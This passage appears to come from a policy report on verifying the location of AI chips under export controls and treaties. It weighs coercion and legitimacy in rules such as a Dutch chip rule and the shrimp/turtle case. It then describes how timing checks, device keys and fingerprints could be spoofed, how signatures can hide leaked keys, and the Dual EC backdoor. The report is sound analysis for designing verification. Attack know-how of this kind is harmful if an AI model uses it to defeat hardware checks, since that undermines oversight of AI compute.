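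### European and Chinese ideas of coercion

The European Union adopted a much broader definition in a 2023 regulation. *Economic coercion by third countries* (2023), the European Parliament's summary of the regulation, defines coercion as a country outside the Union applying or threatening measures that affect trade or investment to push the Union or a member state into a particular choice. The Dutch case easily fits this definition. However, the regulation only helps the Union deter the pressure, negotiate an end to it or retaliate. It does not cancel a rule that a member state has already adopted.

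EU governments would have to agree by a qualified majority that coercion had taken place. If they did, Chinese diplomats could quote an official European finding that the Dutch had acted under duress. The lack of such a finding would be weak evidence that the Dutch had acted freely, because European governments depend on American trade and defence and so have good reasons not to accuse Washington.

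China has its own tradition of argument about imposed agreements. After the nineteenth-century Opium Wars, foreign powers obtained what Chinese governments came to call unequal treaties. According to teaching material from the University of Macerata, the terms of many of these treaties included surrendered territory, foreign troops on Chinese soil and extraterritoriality, which let foreigners in China answer to their own courts. The treaties gave rights to the foreign powers and imposed duties on China. The doctrine of unequal treaties therefore objects both to force in the making of a treaty and to unfair terms. Lawyers have never agreed on how to define an unequal treaty or on whether inequality alone makes one invalid.

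*Unequal Treaties* (Lam, 2023) traces China's grievance over these treaties through successive governments, from the Paris peace conference of 1919 to the People's Republic. Legal procedure did little to help them. According to an account from All Souls College, Oxford, the powers that China was challenging in the 1920s could block the League of Nations assembly, and the international court was unlikely to rule in China's favour. Turkey ended comparable foreign privileges in 1923 after winning a war, but those in China lasted until 1943. An appeals procedure designed by the United States and its allies may not reassure Chinese officials who know this history.

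Renegotiating a treaty did not always remove the inequality either. ante's *Inequality and its Afterlives* (2026) describes how the treaties China renegotiated between the 1920s and the 1940s often preserved real inequalities "under the guise of formal reciprocity". A chip treaty could have the same fault if it required identical location checks in China and Texas but left an American company holding every device key.

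Chinese governments have nevertheless used agreements whose origins they condemned. In May 1969, two months after Chinese and Soviet soldiers fought on the border, Beijing called the tsarist border treaties unequal but offered to use them as the basis for a settlement. Beijing might likewise condemn how the Dutch rule was made and still negotiate over its contents.

### Shrimp, turtles and the terms of a one-sided rule

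The closest ruling by an international tribunal concerned a US ban on shrimp imports. In 1987, as the World Trade Organization (WTO) Appellate Body recounted, the United States began requiring its shrimp trawlers to use turtle excluder devices in certain areas or keep their tows short. These devices are grids that guide turtles out of the net through an opening. Congress later banned shrimp from countries whose turtle protection Washington had not certified. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand challenged the ban at the WTO.

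In October 1998, the Appellate Body, then the WTO's highest court, refused to condemn the ban just because the United States had acted alone and tied access to its market to other countries' policies. According to the journal article *The WTO Appellate Body In Shrimp/Turtle*, the fault was that American officials had applied a "rigid and unbending" standard. In practice, an exporting country had to adopt essentially the same programme as the United States, whatever the conditions in its own waters. The United States even turned away shrimp caught with approved excluders if the fishermen's country lacked a certificate.

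The Appellate Body also objected to how the United States had treated other governments. It had negotiated a convention to protect sea turtles with countries in the Americas but had made no comparable effort with the four complainants. Countries around the Caribbean had three years to adapt, while the complainants had about four months. Governments that applied for certification had no formal hearing and received no written reasons if they were refused.

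The United States kept the ban but revised the guidelines for applying it. Under the new guidelines, a foreign programme based on excluders had to require devices "comparable in effectiveness" to American ones and credibly enforce their use. A government could also propose another method if it protected turtles equally well. American officials opened serious talks with countries around the Indian Ocean.

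Malaysia objected that the United States had to conclude an agreement, not merely negotiate one, before banning imports. Otherwise, Malaysia said in a passage quoted by IATP, an American trade policy institute, any country could offer talks on "its unilaterally defined standards" and then impose them when the talks failed. The WTO Appellate Body rejected the argument in October 2001. It held that good-faith efforts to reach an agreement were enough, because requiring an agreement would have given every negotiating partner a veto.

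By this reasoning, the United States could fix a one-sided rule without starting again. A 150-day deadline would closely resemble the four months that the Appellate Body criticized, especially if favoured allies received more time. The Dutch would have a weaker complaint if they could replace location checks with surprise audits that caught as many smugglers. The MATCH Act draft similarly accepts controls with the same practical effect, but American officials would judge whether an ally's controls qualified.

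The WTO's Appellate Body, rather than Washington, made the final decision in the shrimp case. But it stopped taking new appeals in December 2019, after the United States blocked the appointment of judges, and Washington maintains that each country decides for itself what its security requires. The ruling concerned imports and an environmental exception, so it is an analogy for chip controls rather than a precedent. Even as an analogy, it only partly answers Malaysia's objection, because other countries' programmes were still judged against the American one.

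### Agreement after the old situation has gone

A government can also agree without any threat and still end up worse off. Gruber (1999), in *Rationalist Approaches to International Cooperation*, attributes this to "go-it-alone power". One group of states moves ahead, and the others join because being left out would now be worse than joining, even though they would have preferred that nobody had moved.

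Suppose, using invented numbers, that the Dutch value having no rule at 10, adopting one at 6, and facing American restrictions without one at 4. Complying on day 149 leaves them 2 better off than refusing would, but 4 worse off than when they started. India would see only that the Dutch had agreed.

In *Power Politics and the Free Trade Bandwagon* (1999), Gruber applied the idea to the North American Free Trade Agreement. He argued that the Mexican and Canadian governments joined an arrangement they "genuinely, and intensely, disliked", though nobody had bullied or coerced them. In his later book *Ruling the World*, he explained that many of the winners would have kept benefiting even if the losers had stayed out.

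That gives a way to tell go-it-alone power from coercion in the chip case. If Washington required every exported Nvidia chip to respond to a location check, it would want the checks whether or not the Dutch passed their own law. A Dutch decision to copy the rule would then fit Gruber's pattern. If Washington instead threatened to cut off Dutch chip supplies until the Dutch passed such a law, that would be coercion, because the purpose of the threat would be to change the Dutch decision. Real measures can combine the two. The threatened American controls on ASML would press the Dutch to act, but they would also stop sales that Washington wants to stop anyway.

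Gruber's argument works best for states with no good alternative. Rosecrance, in *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, praised it for explaining why states join institutions even when balance-of-power reasoning favors staying out, but disagreed with Gruber about why states now do less to balance against stronger powers. China, which is building up its own chipmakers, is still balancing. India has fewer alternatives and might sign sooner, so its signature would be weaker evidence of what it thought of the rule.

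*The International Politics of Harmonization* (Simmons, 2001) argues that how American and British financial rules spread in the 1980s and 1990s depended on whether other countries had their own reasons to copy them and how much the dominant country suffered if they did not.

| Financial rule | Did others have reason to copy it? | Did refusal hurt the dominant country? | How the rule spread |
|---|---|---|---|
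| Minimum bank capital | Yes | A great deal | Market pressure, with technical help from an international body |
| Action against money laundering | No | A great deal | Political pressure, much of it through an international body |
| Accounting standards for share listings | Yes | Very little | Companies adopted it to sell shares in New York |
| Sharing information on securities fraud | No | Somewhat | Agreements between pairs of regulators |

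Banks had reason to want strict capital rules at home because investors treated badly regulated banks as risky. By 1994, 92% of 129 countries surveyed reported using an approach like that of the leading financial countries. But secrecy became more profitable for the remaining havens as others gave it up. A 1988 American law threatened to shut foreign banks out of the US payment system unless they recorded large cash deposits, but the law achieved little. In 1989 the leading economies created the Financial Action Task Force, which pressured governments by publicly criticizing weak laws.

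Chip smuggling looks more like money laundering. When one country tightens its checks, resellers elsewhere can charge more, and the United States is harmed if the chips reach China. Simmons's framework would therefore predict American pressure, perhaps through a new international body that monitored its members. India would be wrong to take a long membership list as evidence that the members had freely chosen the rule. Simmons makes a similar point about accounting, where an international committee put its name on standards that were mostly American.

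The Senate's chip security bill offers foreign partners the prospect of larger shipments, which could give their governments a reason of their own to copy the rule, as governments had with bank capital rules. With such an incentive, the Dutch might have adopted it without a deadline.

The framework needs some adjustment for chips. Simmons assumes that the dominant country is so strong that other countries' refusal to follow its rules would never make it reverse them. The United States depends on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories, and it has withdrawn some of its own chip controls. Simmons also admits that the framework fits information sharing least well. By the end of 1997, American regulators had more than ninety agreements and similar arrangements with foreign counterparts to give each other evidence they needed. A similar exchange would give India more control over chip records than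 it would have if only the Commerce Department could open them.

### Judging the rule by how it works now

Few international bodies could claim authority if it required willing consent. Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, point out that joining the WTO is "hardly voluntary" for a weak democracy, because it would suffer badly by staying out. They reject the view that an institution is legitimate simply because states created it by consent. Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, goes further and argues that international institutions can gain some legitimacy from what they achieve, even if nobody agreed to them in free and fair conditions. On either view, the events of day 149 would not permanently disqualify the Dutch rule.

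Buchanan and Keohane, however, do not think good results are enough to make an institution legitimate. They presume it is illegitimate unless democratic states continue to consent to it. In the fifth year of the Dutch rule, the test would be whether the Dutch parliament could repeal it without punishment. If Washington could respond to repeal by restoring its own controls, as the MATCH Act draft would require for chipmaking machines, the Dutch would still face the original threat.

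They add three tests, and an institution has a stronger claim the better it does on each. The institution must not persist in serious injustice, above all violations of basic human rights. A check that locates a chip to within 50 miles would probably pass. The institution must also provide benefits that no feasible alternative could significantly improve on without excessive switching costs. The Dutch rule might pass this test in 2028 but fail it in 2035 if engineers have built the jointly designed equipment that many researchers prefer by then.

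The third test is integrity, which requires an institution to follow the procedures and pursue the goals it announces. Buchanan and Keohane cite evidence that the International Monetary Fund was more lenient in the 1990s toward borrowers with rich and powerful patrons. A chip inspection system would also fail this test if it granted waivers to politically useful buyers.

Outsiders need information to apply any of these tests. Buchanan and Keohane compare an institution that withholds it to a used-car seller who will not let the buyer's mechanic look under the bonnet, so the buyer may reasonably assume the worst. They also want outsiders to be able to challenge whom the institution answers to. The World Bank, for example, was highly accountable, but mainly to its largest donors. A Dutch inspectorate that reported faithfully to Washington would have the same weakness, and publishing its error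 rates would only partly correct that weakness. India would also need a way to dispute a finding and to propose changes to the checks.

Buchanan and Keohane wrote these standards for international bodies, and the US Commerce Department does not claim a right to govern India. The standards would apply more directly once a treaty organization took over the Dutch records. Buchanan and Keohane also give special weight to democracies, arguing that governments which systematically violate their citizens' rights have no legitimacy to pass on by consenting. Beijing would hardly accept a test that gave its consent so little weight. A verification system could therefore meet the standards and still lack sociological legitimacy with one of the governments whose AI projects it most needed to check.

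They also mention a practical reason why a rule's origin matters. Support that depends on fear can disappear when the threat stops being credible. If Dutch officials ran the checks only because Washington insisted, they might stop once Washington lost interest, perhaps just as the treaty came to depend on the checks.

### The ally's complaint and the third state's

The Dutch could complain that someone forced them to act. India faced no deadline, so its complaint would instead be that other governments had settled the rule without asking it.

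Fixing one of these complaints would not fix the other. If the American deadline law expired and the Dutch parliament then voted freely to keep the rule, the Dutch would have little left to object to, but India would have no more say than before. If treaty negotiators instead let India help rewrite the rule, India's objection would weaken, though the Dutch might still resent how the rule began.

The pressure on the Dutch would still give India reason to doubt that their inspectors would contradict Washington. If the inspectors had already publicly contradicted Washington once over an Indian company's chips, India could learn more from that than from the date the rule passed. It could learn much less from several years without such a disagreement, because nobody would have tested the inspectors' independence.

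India might not be entirely free to choose either. If rejecting the Dutch records meant losing access to advanced chips, it would face the same kind of pressure the Dutch had faced. Supplier countries could reduce that pressure by promising to keep selling on existing terms whatever India decided about the treaty.

A free Dutch vote or a say in the rule would not satisfy China as long as the rule denied it chips. India's objection would be easier to meet. In 1998 it argued, in part, that Washington had judged foreign governments without giving them a hearing or reasons. A right to challenge findings and a vote on future changes would address a similar complaint about chip rules, even if American engineers had written the entire first version.

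## Whether a state can check a chip made by a country it distrusts

A right to challenge a finding would be of little use to India if only American engineers could vouch for the evidence. In a location check, the evidence is a number that an Nvidia chip has signed and a time that someone's server has measured. Indian engineers could inspect some of the equipment that produced this evidence but would have to trust the rest.

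### Timing a signed reply

Most later proposals build on *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank. It advised against relying on satellite positioning, because about $200 of equipment is enough to fake GPS signals. It preferred measuring how long a chip takes to reply to a message, which can locate the chip with a margin of error between 10 and 1,000 kilometres.

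The check uses two linked numbers, a device key that stays secret inside the chip and a public key that anyone may have. The manufacturer issues a certificate stating that the pair belongs to a genuine chip.

1. A landmark server picks a random number, sends it to the chip and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its device key and returns the signature.
3. The landmark stops the clock and uses the public key to confirm that this chip signed this number.

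The number must be new and unpredictable each time. Otherwise the owner could have the chip sign the answers in advance, store them on an ordinary computer near the landmark and ship the chip abroad.

No signal travels faster than light, and this one has to go there and back, so:

distance ≤ speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a chip's reply takes 6 milliseconds and the signal travels through glass fibre at about 200 kilometres a millisecond, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away, because the signal has to go there and back. At the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 kilometres a millisecond, the limit is 900 kilometres. An inspector should use the larger figure if the owner might have built a microwave link, since radio signals cross air at almost the vacuum speed. The measured time includes the time the chip spends signing its reply, so each millisecond of signing adds 100 kilometres to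 the fibre limit.

An owner can delay a chip's reply but cannot send it before the random number arrives, so changing the timing can only make the chip look farther away. A 6-millisecond reply to a landmark in Kuala Lumpur shows that the chip is not in mainland China. If the owner slowed the reply to 30 milliseconds, the maximum distance the signal could have travelled through fibre would grow to 3,000 kilometres. Guangzhou is within that range, so the reply to this landmark would no longer rule out mainland China.

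Supporters of the Chip Security Act emphasize that attackers can only add delay, as Dorsey (2026) wrote in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*. But Avellar and Grunewald warn that an owner could shorten the delay with dark fibre, a private cable that no other traffic slows down.

The disagreement comes from two ways of converting reply time into distance. The speed of light sets an upper bound, but this is often much larger than the real distance because internet traffic takes detours and waits in queues. An unsigned follow-up, also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips*, would shrink the bound by measuring how far replies usually travel in a given time and setting a limit that about 95% of the measurements fall within. Suppose that limit is 350 kilometres for a 6-millisecond reply. An owner with dark fibre might get the same reply time from 550 kilometres away, which the speed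 of light allows, so the estimate would be wrong. The estimate may be good enough to catch an ordinary smuggler, but a treaty inspector facing a government with its own cables would need the speed-of-light bound, and landmarks close enough to make it useful.

### Tests on real chips

Engineers have already tried location checks on Nvidia's H100. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that the demonstration used Google cloud servers as landmarks. This suggests that a government could rent much of the network. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* reports that Nvidia has also developed optional software that estimates which country a chip is in by timing its communication with Nvidia's own servers. That version would be of little use to a customer who distrusted Nvidia, because Nvidia would supply the chip, the cryptographic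 key and the clock used for the timing.

The most detailed published measurements come from Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*. They rented cloud machines and timed connections between them and servers at known locations. For two of the machines, they used RIPE Atlas, a public network of measuring devices.

| Machine | Landmarks that gave a time | Result | False locations rejected |
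|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 | 169 | Within 44 km of the claimed site | 11 of 11 |
| Nvidia V100 | 167 | Within 270 km of the claimed site | 11 of 11 |
| A machine said to be in Sofia | 30 | Tightest circle had a radius of 3,168 km | 9 of 10 |

The Sofia test accepted Reykjavik as well as Sofia. The density of nearby landmarks explains much of the difference between the other two results. A data centre in a region with few landmarks would get a less precise result than one in western Europe, even if its owner were honest.

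One of the 169 devices in the B200 test reported a reply in under a millisecond, which was physically impossible given how far away its registered location was. Its operator had probably registered it in the wrong place. Alpay and Alpay discarded that reading and kept the 168 that agreed. If they had required every landmark's circle to contain the machine, this one bad landmark would have ruled out the B200's true location. A treaty would need a rule for discarding readings that is agreed in advance, because anyone who could choose the rule after seeing the results could use it to clear a friend or accuse a rival.

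As far as is known, nobody was using the rented machines to cheat. The landmarks also timed the server's network connection, not a signature from the chip. The results therefore show how precise the timing can be, but not how well the whole check resists cheating.

### What has to be trusted

A dishonest party could interfere with a location check at several points, and a foreign government can guard some of them much better than others.

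| Part of the check | Possible abuse | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Device key | Someone keeps a copy and answers from another place | Make a new key after delivery, in front of inspectors |
| Certificate | The manufacturer certifies an imitation chip | Require several parties to sign each certificate |
| Firmware, the chip's built-in software | It signs for a distant machine or hides data in replies | Publish the code and compare it with what the chip runs |
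| Landmark servers | They report false times or positions, or reveal random numbers early | Let each bloc run its own |
| Register of results | Its keeper deletes, alters or withholds entries | Give every party a copy |

The register and the landmarks are the easiest parts to move out of American control. Alpay and Alpay published the identification numbers of their RIPE Atlas measurements, so anyone can download the same times and redo the calculation. Transformer cites an estimate of about $25,000 a year for each landmark, so India could run 20 for about $500,000 a year.

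If the United States ran all the landmarks near Texas, it could give American data centres the random numbers in advance. Landmarks run by separate governments would remove this weakness. A Chinese landmark in Mexico or an Indian one in Texas would generate its own numbers and use its own clock, so no government could falsify the others' readings.

But the landmarks would all check the same device key, so a computer in Texas with a copy of that key would satisfy all of them even if the chip were elsewhere.

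Someone with a copied key could also frame an innocent owner. Suppose a computer in Shenzhen answered a nearby landmark with the key of a chip in Abu Dhabi. The Emirati company that owns the chip would appear to have smuggled it to China. The company could clear itself of smuggling by having the real chip answer at the same moment, which would prove that a copy of the key existed. That would not show whether the manufacturer had kept the copy or the company had extracted it.

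Copying a key leaves no mark on the chip. Inspectors could cut open a random sample of chips and confirm that every circuit matched the design, and still not know whether a computer at the factory had saved the keys. Inspecting chips therefore cannot fully replace trust in their maker. Having the chip make a new key in front of inspectors would help, if the chip's design allowed it, but they would then have to trust the circuit that generates the chip's random numbers. A designer who had made those numbers predictable could work out the new key.

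Published firmware has a similar limit. The usual way to check which code a chip is running is to request a signed summary from the chip itself. A government that distrusts the hardware has no strong reason to believe that summary. According to the unsigned proposal, most AI chips also cannot carry out the check on their own, so the server's main processor would relay the messages, and the government might distrust that processor's maker too.

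IAPS expected its proposed location check, combined with a chip registry, to make large-scale cheating impractical for most opponents other than states, but a treaty's inspectors would have to worry about cheating by states.

### The security record of AI chips

Owners can attack the key as well. A company that wanted to move its chips would have them in its own building, where it could use all the time and equipment available to it. Tee and Happel (2026) write in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that Nvidia did not design its key-protecting features to resist advanced attacks by someone with physical access. They think such an attacker could potentially extract the keys with focused ion beams, which cut into circuits, or laser-scanning microscopes.

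The record of similar products gives little reason for confidence in their security. Baker and colleagues found several cases in which individual researchers with small budgets had defeated the hardware security of leading companies. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel Trusted Platform Module, which guards secret keys, despite its high security certification. Avellar and Grunewald propose storing the keys for location checks in this kind of component. In 2024 Intel counted 55 newly discovered vulnerabilities in the technologies that it and its rival AMD use to protect data and establish a chip's identity.

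Some products have become more secure. People routinely broke the startup protections of iPhones in the early and middle 2010s, whereas publicly known methods now work only on phones with software several years out of date. The security of AI chips has had less attention. The experts whom Baker and colleagues interviewed favoured putting security functions in a separate, dedicated part of the chip, which leading AI chips lacked. They also said hardware companies seldom invite the best outside laboratories to attack their products.

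Hardware flaws are expensive to correct because a manufacturer usually cannot repair a circuit after making it. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. They expect security features inside AI chips to have irreparable flaws unless governments and companies make a major effort, but say the existing features might be secure enough. They worry most about complex features. A location check, which only has to sign a number, is more likely to be secure than a feature that must report accurately on everything the chip computes.

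A flaw that lets a chip's owner cheat mainly harms the inspecting side. A rival that designed or manufactured the chip could go further and add a weakness that only it knew about. Baker and colleagues think extensive disclosure of designs might help, but the basic step of scanning a finished chip's layout and confirming that it matches the designer's files is on their list of open research problems.

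Inspectors can also test how a device behaves. *Cybersecurity for Nuclear Arms Control Monitoring and Safeguards Projects* describes work by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, an American government laboratory, on detecting tampering in arms-monitoring equipment kept in foreign countries. The laboratory's method, differential fuzz testing, feeds many varied inputs to comparable devices and looks for differences in their responses. This could expose a crude alteration, but it would almost certainly miss a backdoor activated only by one particular 256-bit number. If the designer had put the backdoor in every chip, inspectors would also have no clean chip for comparison.

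### Fingerprints in place of keys

Tee and Happel would avoid the device key. No two chips leave the factory identical, and software can measure the differences. In their test, many parts of a chip race to update the same counter, and the order in which they do so forms a fingerprint. A number called a seed changes the conditions of the race, so each seed gives a different fingerprint. Inspectors would record a chip's fingerprints for many secret seeds before it went into use, and later ask without warning for the fingerprint from one of those seeds.

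This would appeal to a state that distrusts the manufacturer. India, for example, could record the fingerprints itself, using seeds it kept secret, and would not need Nvidia to certify anything.

Tee and Happel tested 24 rented H200s with two seeds and ten runs per seed. A single run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time, and the better of two runs did so every time. Twenty-four chips is a small sample of the millions in use, and the researchers have not shown that fingerprints stay the same for years or after a chip is moved. They also need to show that nobody can simulate a chip well enough to predict its responses. The manufacturer would be the most likely to succeed at this because it knows the design best.

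The test's running time is a bigger obstacle for a location check. Each run took about 2.9 seconds, long enough for light in fibre to circle the world several times. The landmark would have to subtract the expected computing time and treat the rest as travel time. An owner who made the test run 1% faster, perhaps by speeding up the chip's clock, would save 29 milliseconds, enough to hide a move of 2,900 kilometres. To keep the error below 100 kilometres, inspectors would need to know the computing time to within about 0.03%.

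Alpay and Alpay also fingerprint each chip by how long its different parts take to reach its memory. On one chip the pattern barely changed during six hours at full load. They argue that the fingerprint prevents an owner from placing a decoy near the landmarks to answer for a chip elsewhere. But they measured the fingerprint and the network delay separately, so a decoy could have answered the timing probes while the real chip produced its fingerprint in another country. To prevent this, the chip would have to produce the fingerprint within the timed interval, which brings back the problem of the 2.9 seconds.

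### The sensors for a nuclear test ban

American engineers faced an older version of this problem in the early 1970s, when they designed earthquake sensors to go inside the Soviet Union and detect underground nuclear tests. Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia National Laboratories, worked on it for almost two decades. In *A Natural Taxonomy for Digital Information Authentication Schemes* (1988), he explained that the Soviet Union had to be able to read every message to be sure the sensors weren't sending out other intelligence. The United States also had to know that the Soviets had not altered or forged the data.

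These demands conflicted because, with the encryption of the time, anyone who had the key to read a message could also forge one. In 1972 Simmons and two colleagues found a compromise. The sensor would send its data unencrypted, followed by a short encrypted code calculated from the whole message. The Americans would hand over the key afterwards so the Soviets could confirm that the code hid no other information, but until then the Soviets would have to trust them.

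Public-key cryptography, which uses a secret key to create messages and a different key to check them, removed the wait. The sensor would encrypt its data with the secret key and erase that key if anyone tampered with the package. The Soviets would hold the other key, so they could read each message before letting it leave the country but could not forge one. A location check also relies on separate keys.

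Outside judges still could not rely on the sensor's messages, because the Americans knew its secret key and could have forged them. If the Americans had taken evidence of a Soviet test to the United Nations, Moscow could have called it a fabrication, and Washington could not have proved otherwise. The Emirates could likewise call an incriminating location check a forgery if they suspected that Nvidia or the American government held copies of the device keys. Even a true accusation might then fail to persuade India or Brazil.

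Simmons's group first considered making one key from secrets contributed by the host, the monitor and a third party, so that none of them would know the whole key. They gave this up because the parties would still have had to trust the equipment that combined the secrets. Instead, each party would build its own authentication device and protect its own key, and the data would pass through all the devices in turn. No party could forge a message alone or discredit the record by publishing its own key. *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, Simmons's later account of the scheme, states that "each participant need only trust the part of the whole which he contributed".

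A similar arrangement for AI chips would have American, Chinese and Indian devices each sign the reply. This would deal with both the copied key and the accusation of forgery. But Simmons assumed that a trustworthy sensor already existed and that the only danger was interference with its data. A location check has no separate sensor, because it measures the position of whatever signs the reply. Three trustworthy signing devices attached to a server would prove only their own location, so the owner could still unplug the AI chip and take it away.

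Something physical would have to hold them together, such as the self-disabling enclosure designed for guarantee processors. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that a version for location checks would take one to two years to develop and another year to mass-produce and fit to existing chips. The enclosure would stop an owner from stealing the key, but it would not protect against copies of the key made before the enclosure was sealed, so it would work best with the jointly designed processors that Aarne and Petrie proposed.

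### Information hidden in a valid signature

A host that reads every message can still miss information hidden in it. Simmons (1998) recalled in *The history of subliminal channels* that in 1978 the United States was considering a way to let the Soviet Union count American Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. The Soviets needed signed messages that the Americans could not forge. Simmons realized that the signatures could secretly carry information, such as a silo's location.

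The political background is less certain than the mathematics. ScienceBlogs (2018) reported a reader's objection that the SALT II arms treaty did not require the Minuteman limit in Simmons's story, and suggested that Simmons might have confused two missiles. The United States never used the system, and Simmons said the reason was its cost, not the flaw.

In the simplest example in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985), a device has two secret keys, but the host believes there is only one. The host's checking key accepts signatures made with either key for the same message, so the device can use the first key to send a hidden 0 and the second to send a hidden 1. The host finds the message it expected, while a receiver who knows both keys can tell which one the device used.

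A device can do the same with only one key. In some common signature schemes, the signer chooses a fresh random number for each signature, so one message can have many valid signatures. *The Newton Channel*, by Anderson, Vaudenay and colleagues, explains that the signer can keep trying numbers until ten chosen bits of the signature match the data it is sending. That takes about a thousand attempts, which is little work for a computer. Ten bits have 1,024 possible values, enough to give each of the 1,000 silos its own number.

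Every reply to a location check is a signature that leaves a data centre. If a chip were built to hide ten bits in each signature, it could leak a 256-bit encryption key in 26 replies, or slightly more than a day of hourly checks. The recipient might then be able to decrypt a stolen copy of an AI model. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is right that location software need not reveal anything about a chip's work, but a Chinese owner of American chips could not tell from the replies whether the software was secretly doing so. An American company would have the same worry if a treaty put a Chinese signing device in its Texas data centre.

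Designers can close this route by using signatures that allow only one valid answer to each random number. A rigged chip could still signal by replying slightly earlier or later, because the landmark must measure the reply time to check the chip's location. The owner could hide those differences by holding every reply until a fixed time after the random number arrives, but each millisecond of waiting would add 100 kilometres to the radius of the area in which the chip might be.

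## How other states have received American-designed security standards

Governments and companies rely on foreign security technology even though no inspection can rule out every hidden function in a chip. Since the late 1990s, American agencies and companies have offered other countries several encryption standards and a security chip. Those countries adopted some willingly and fought others. If the procedure behind each standard explains these different reactions, a better procedure might also make an American chip security rule more acceptable abroad.

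### The Advanced Encryption Standard

In January 1997 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began looking for a new American standard cipher, a method of scrambling data so that only someone with the right key can read it. NIST is part of the Commerce Department, which would also write the chip security rule. IBM had designed the existing cipher in the 1970s with advice from the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic spy agency. IBM and the NSA kept the reasons for some design choices secret, and outsiders suspected a hidden weakness for years. In the 1990s the public learned that those choices had protected the cipher against a kind of attack that outside researchers had not yet discovered when it was designed.

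This time NIST worked in public. According to NIST's *AES Development*, the agency asked for fully disclosed ciphers that anyone in the world could use free of charge. Cryptographers from many countries submitted 15. NIST invited everyone to attack them, and the entrants had a strong motive to find faults in one another's work. In 1999 NIST chose five finalists and published a report on the selection. The finalists' designers discussed criticism of their ciphers at an open conference in New York in April 2000.

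That October NIST chose Rijndael, a cipher by two Belgians, Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, over entries from three American companies. NIST said Rijndael had the "best combination of security, performance, efficiency, implementation and flexibility", according to Route Fifty's *NIST selects algorithm for a new Advanced Encryption Standard* (2000). It also published a long technical report on the decision. Daemen and Rijmen explained their design choices in *Rijndael* (2001), an article in a magazine for programmers. After another round of comments, the cipher became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) in November 2001, almost five years after the first announcement.

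AES now protects web traffic, Wi-Fi and stored files around the world. By 2020 more than 5,700 implementations had passed NIST's conformance tests. But Americans ran the competition that selected AES and did not design the cipher itself, so its success cannot show how other countries would have received an American cipher chosen in the same way.

### Dual_EC_DRBG

Computers make encryption keys from random numbers. A random number generator stretches a little true randomness into a long series of numbers that nobody should be able to predict. Dual_EC_DRBG, or Dual EC, was a generator supplied by the NSA that used two fixed, public constants. Whoever chose the constants could have kept a secret that let them predict the output.

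To illustrate the trick with small numbers, suppose the constants are 5 and 10, and the generator keeps only the remainder after dividing each result by 23.

1. The generator's secret number is 7. It publishes the remainder of 5⁷, which is 17.
2. It takes the remainder of 10⁷, which is 14, as its next secret number.
3. An outsider sees the 17. With numbers hundreds of bits long, nobody knows a practical way to work back from it to the 7, so the 14 should stay secret too.
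4. The designer, however, picked 10 because it is the remainder of 5³. The designer raises 17 to the power 3, which gives 4,913, and the remainder is 14.

The designer now has the generator's next secret number and can predict all its later output. This works because raising 5 to the power 7 and then 3 gives the same result as raising it to the power 3 and then 7.

Dual EC replaces these remainders with points on an elliptic curve, which have similar arithmetic. In *Dual EC*, Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015) describe an experiment they ran with other researchers. They did not know the secret behind the real constants, so they put their own into commercial software. Using a small computing cluster, they broke an encrypted web connection in about two seconds when it used one company's library and in about three hours when it used Microsoft's.

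Dual EC became an international standard before it became an American one. By 2003 a committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members are national standards bodies, had drafted a standard on random numbers that did not include Dual EC. Of the 24 voting countries, 19 approved the draft. The United States objected to the whole document and attached a 153-page replacement that contained Dual EC with the NSA's constants. In 2005 ISO published a standard that included Dual EC, and NIST adopted the algorithm in 2006.

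People inside the standards process had doubts. In October 2004 a NIST cryptographer asked another participant where one of the constants came from. The participant replied that it was in essence a public key made from some random private key, which is the secret an attacker would need. The NSA had rejected a safer way of generating the constant and would not let the participant discuss the idea publicly. NIST's standard let users generate their own constants, but a product had to use the NSA's constants to get government certification.

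Two Microsoft researchers showed publicly in August 2007 how a hidden key to Dual EC would work. NIST kept the standard, saying it had no evidence that anyone held the key. In 2013 newspapers, citing documents leaked by former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, reported that the NSA had engineered the weakness. NIST then advised against using Dual EC and dropped it in 2014. ISO also withdrew its endorsement.

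Nobody has publicly proved that the NSA kept the secret number. Richard George, a former NSA official, said the agency wanted the generator in the standard so that the NSA could use it. But the NSA could not prove that it had destroyed the number, just as Nvidia could not prove that it had kept no copies of its device keys. China's complaint about Nvidia's H20 chip therefore has a precedent, but that precedent is not evidence about the H20 itself.

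The Dual EC case also casts doubt on two common remedies for distrust, publishing a design and having an international body approve it. Outsiders found the flaw by reading the published design, but they had no power to remove it. ISO's approval made the standard international but not neutral. A treaty organization could repeat this mistake if one delegation wrote the technical text and the others lacked the time or expertise to question it.

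### Simon and Speck

The NSA published two more ciphers in 2013, Simon for hardware and Speck for software. Both were meant for small devices with little computing power. In 2014 the United States proposed them to ISO, and this time other countries resisted.

Some of the strongest opposition came from American allies and partners. *Distrustful U.S. allies force spy agency to back down in encryption fight* (Menn, 2017) reported that experts from Germany, Japan and Israel feared the NSA was promoting the ciphers because it knew how to break them. An Israeli delegate, Orr Dunkelman, said, "I don't trust the designers." A German delegate asked how ISO could expect companies to use algorithms from a source that had compromised ISO standards a few years earlier. Norway also objected early on, while Russia supported the proposal.

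A British delegate, Chris Mitchell, backed the ciphers because nobody had broken them, but acknowledged that trust in American government participants had become "non-existent". Mitchell thought delegates should have judged the mathematics and ignored its source. But the NSA might have known of attacks that academics had not found, so the absence of a published attack was less reassuring than it would have been for a cipher from a university.

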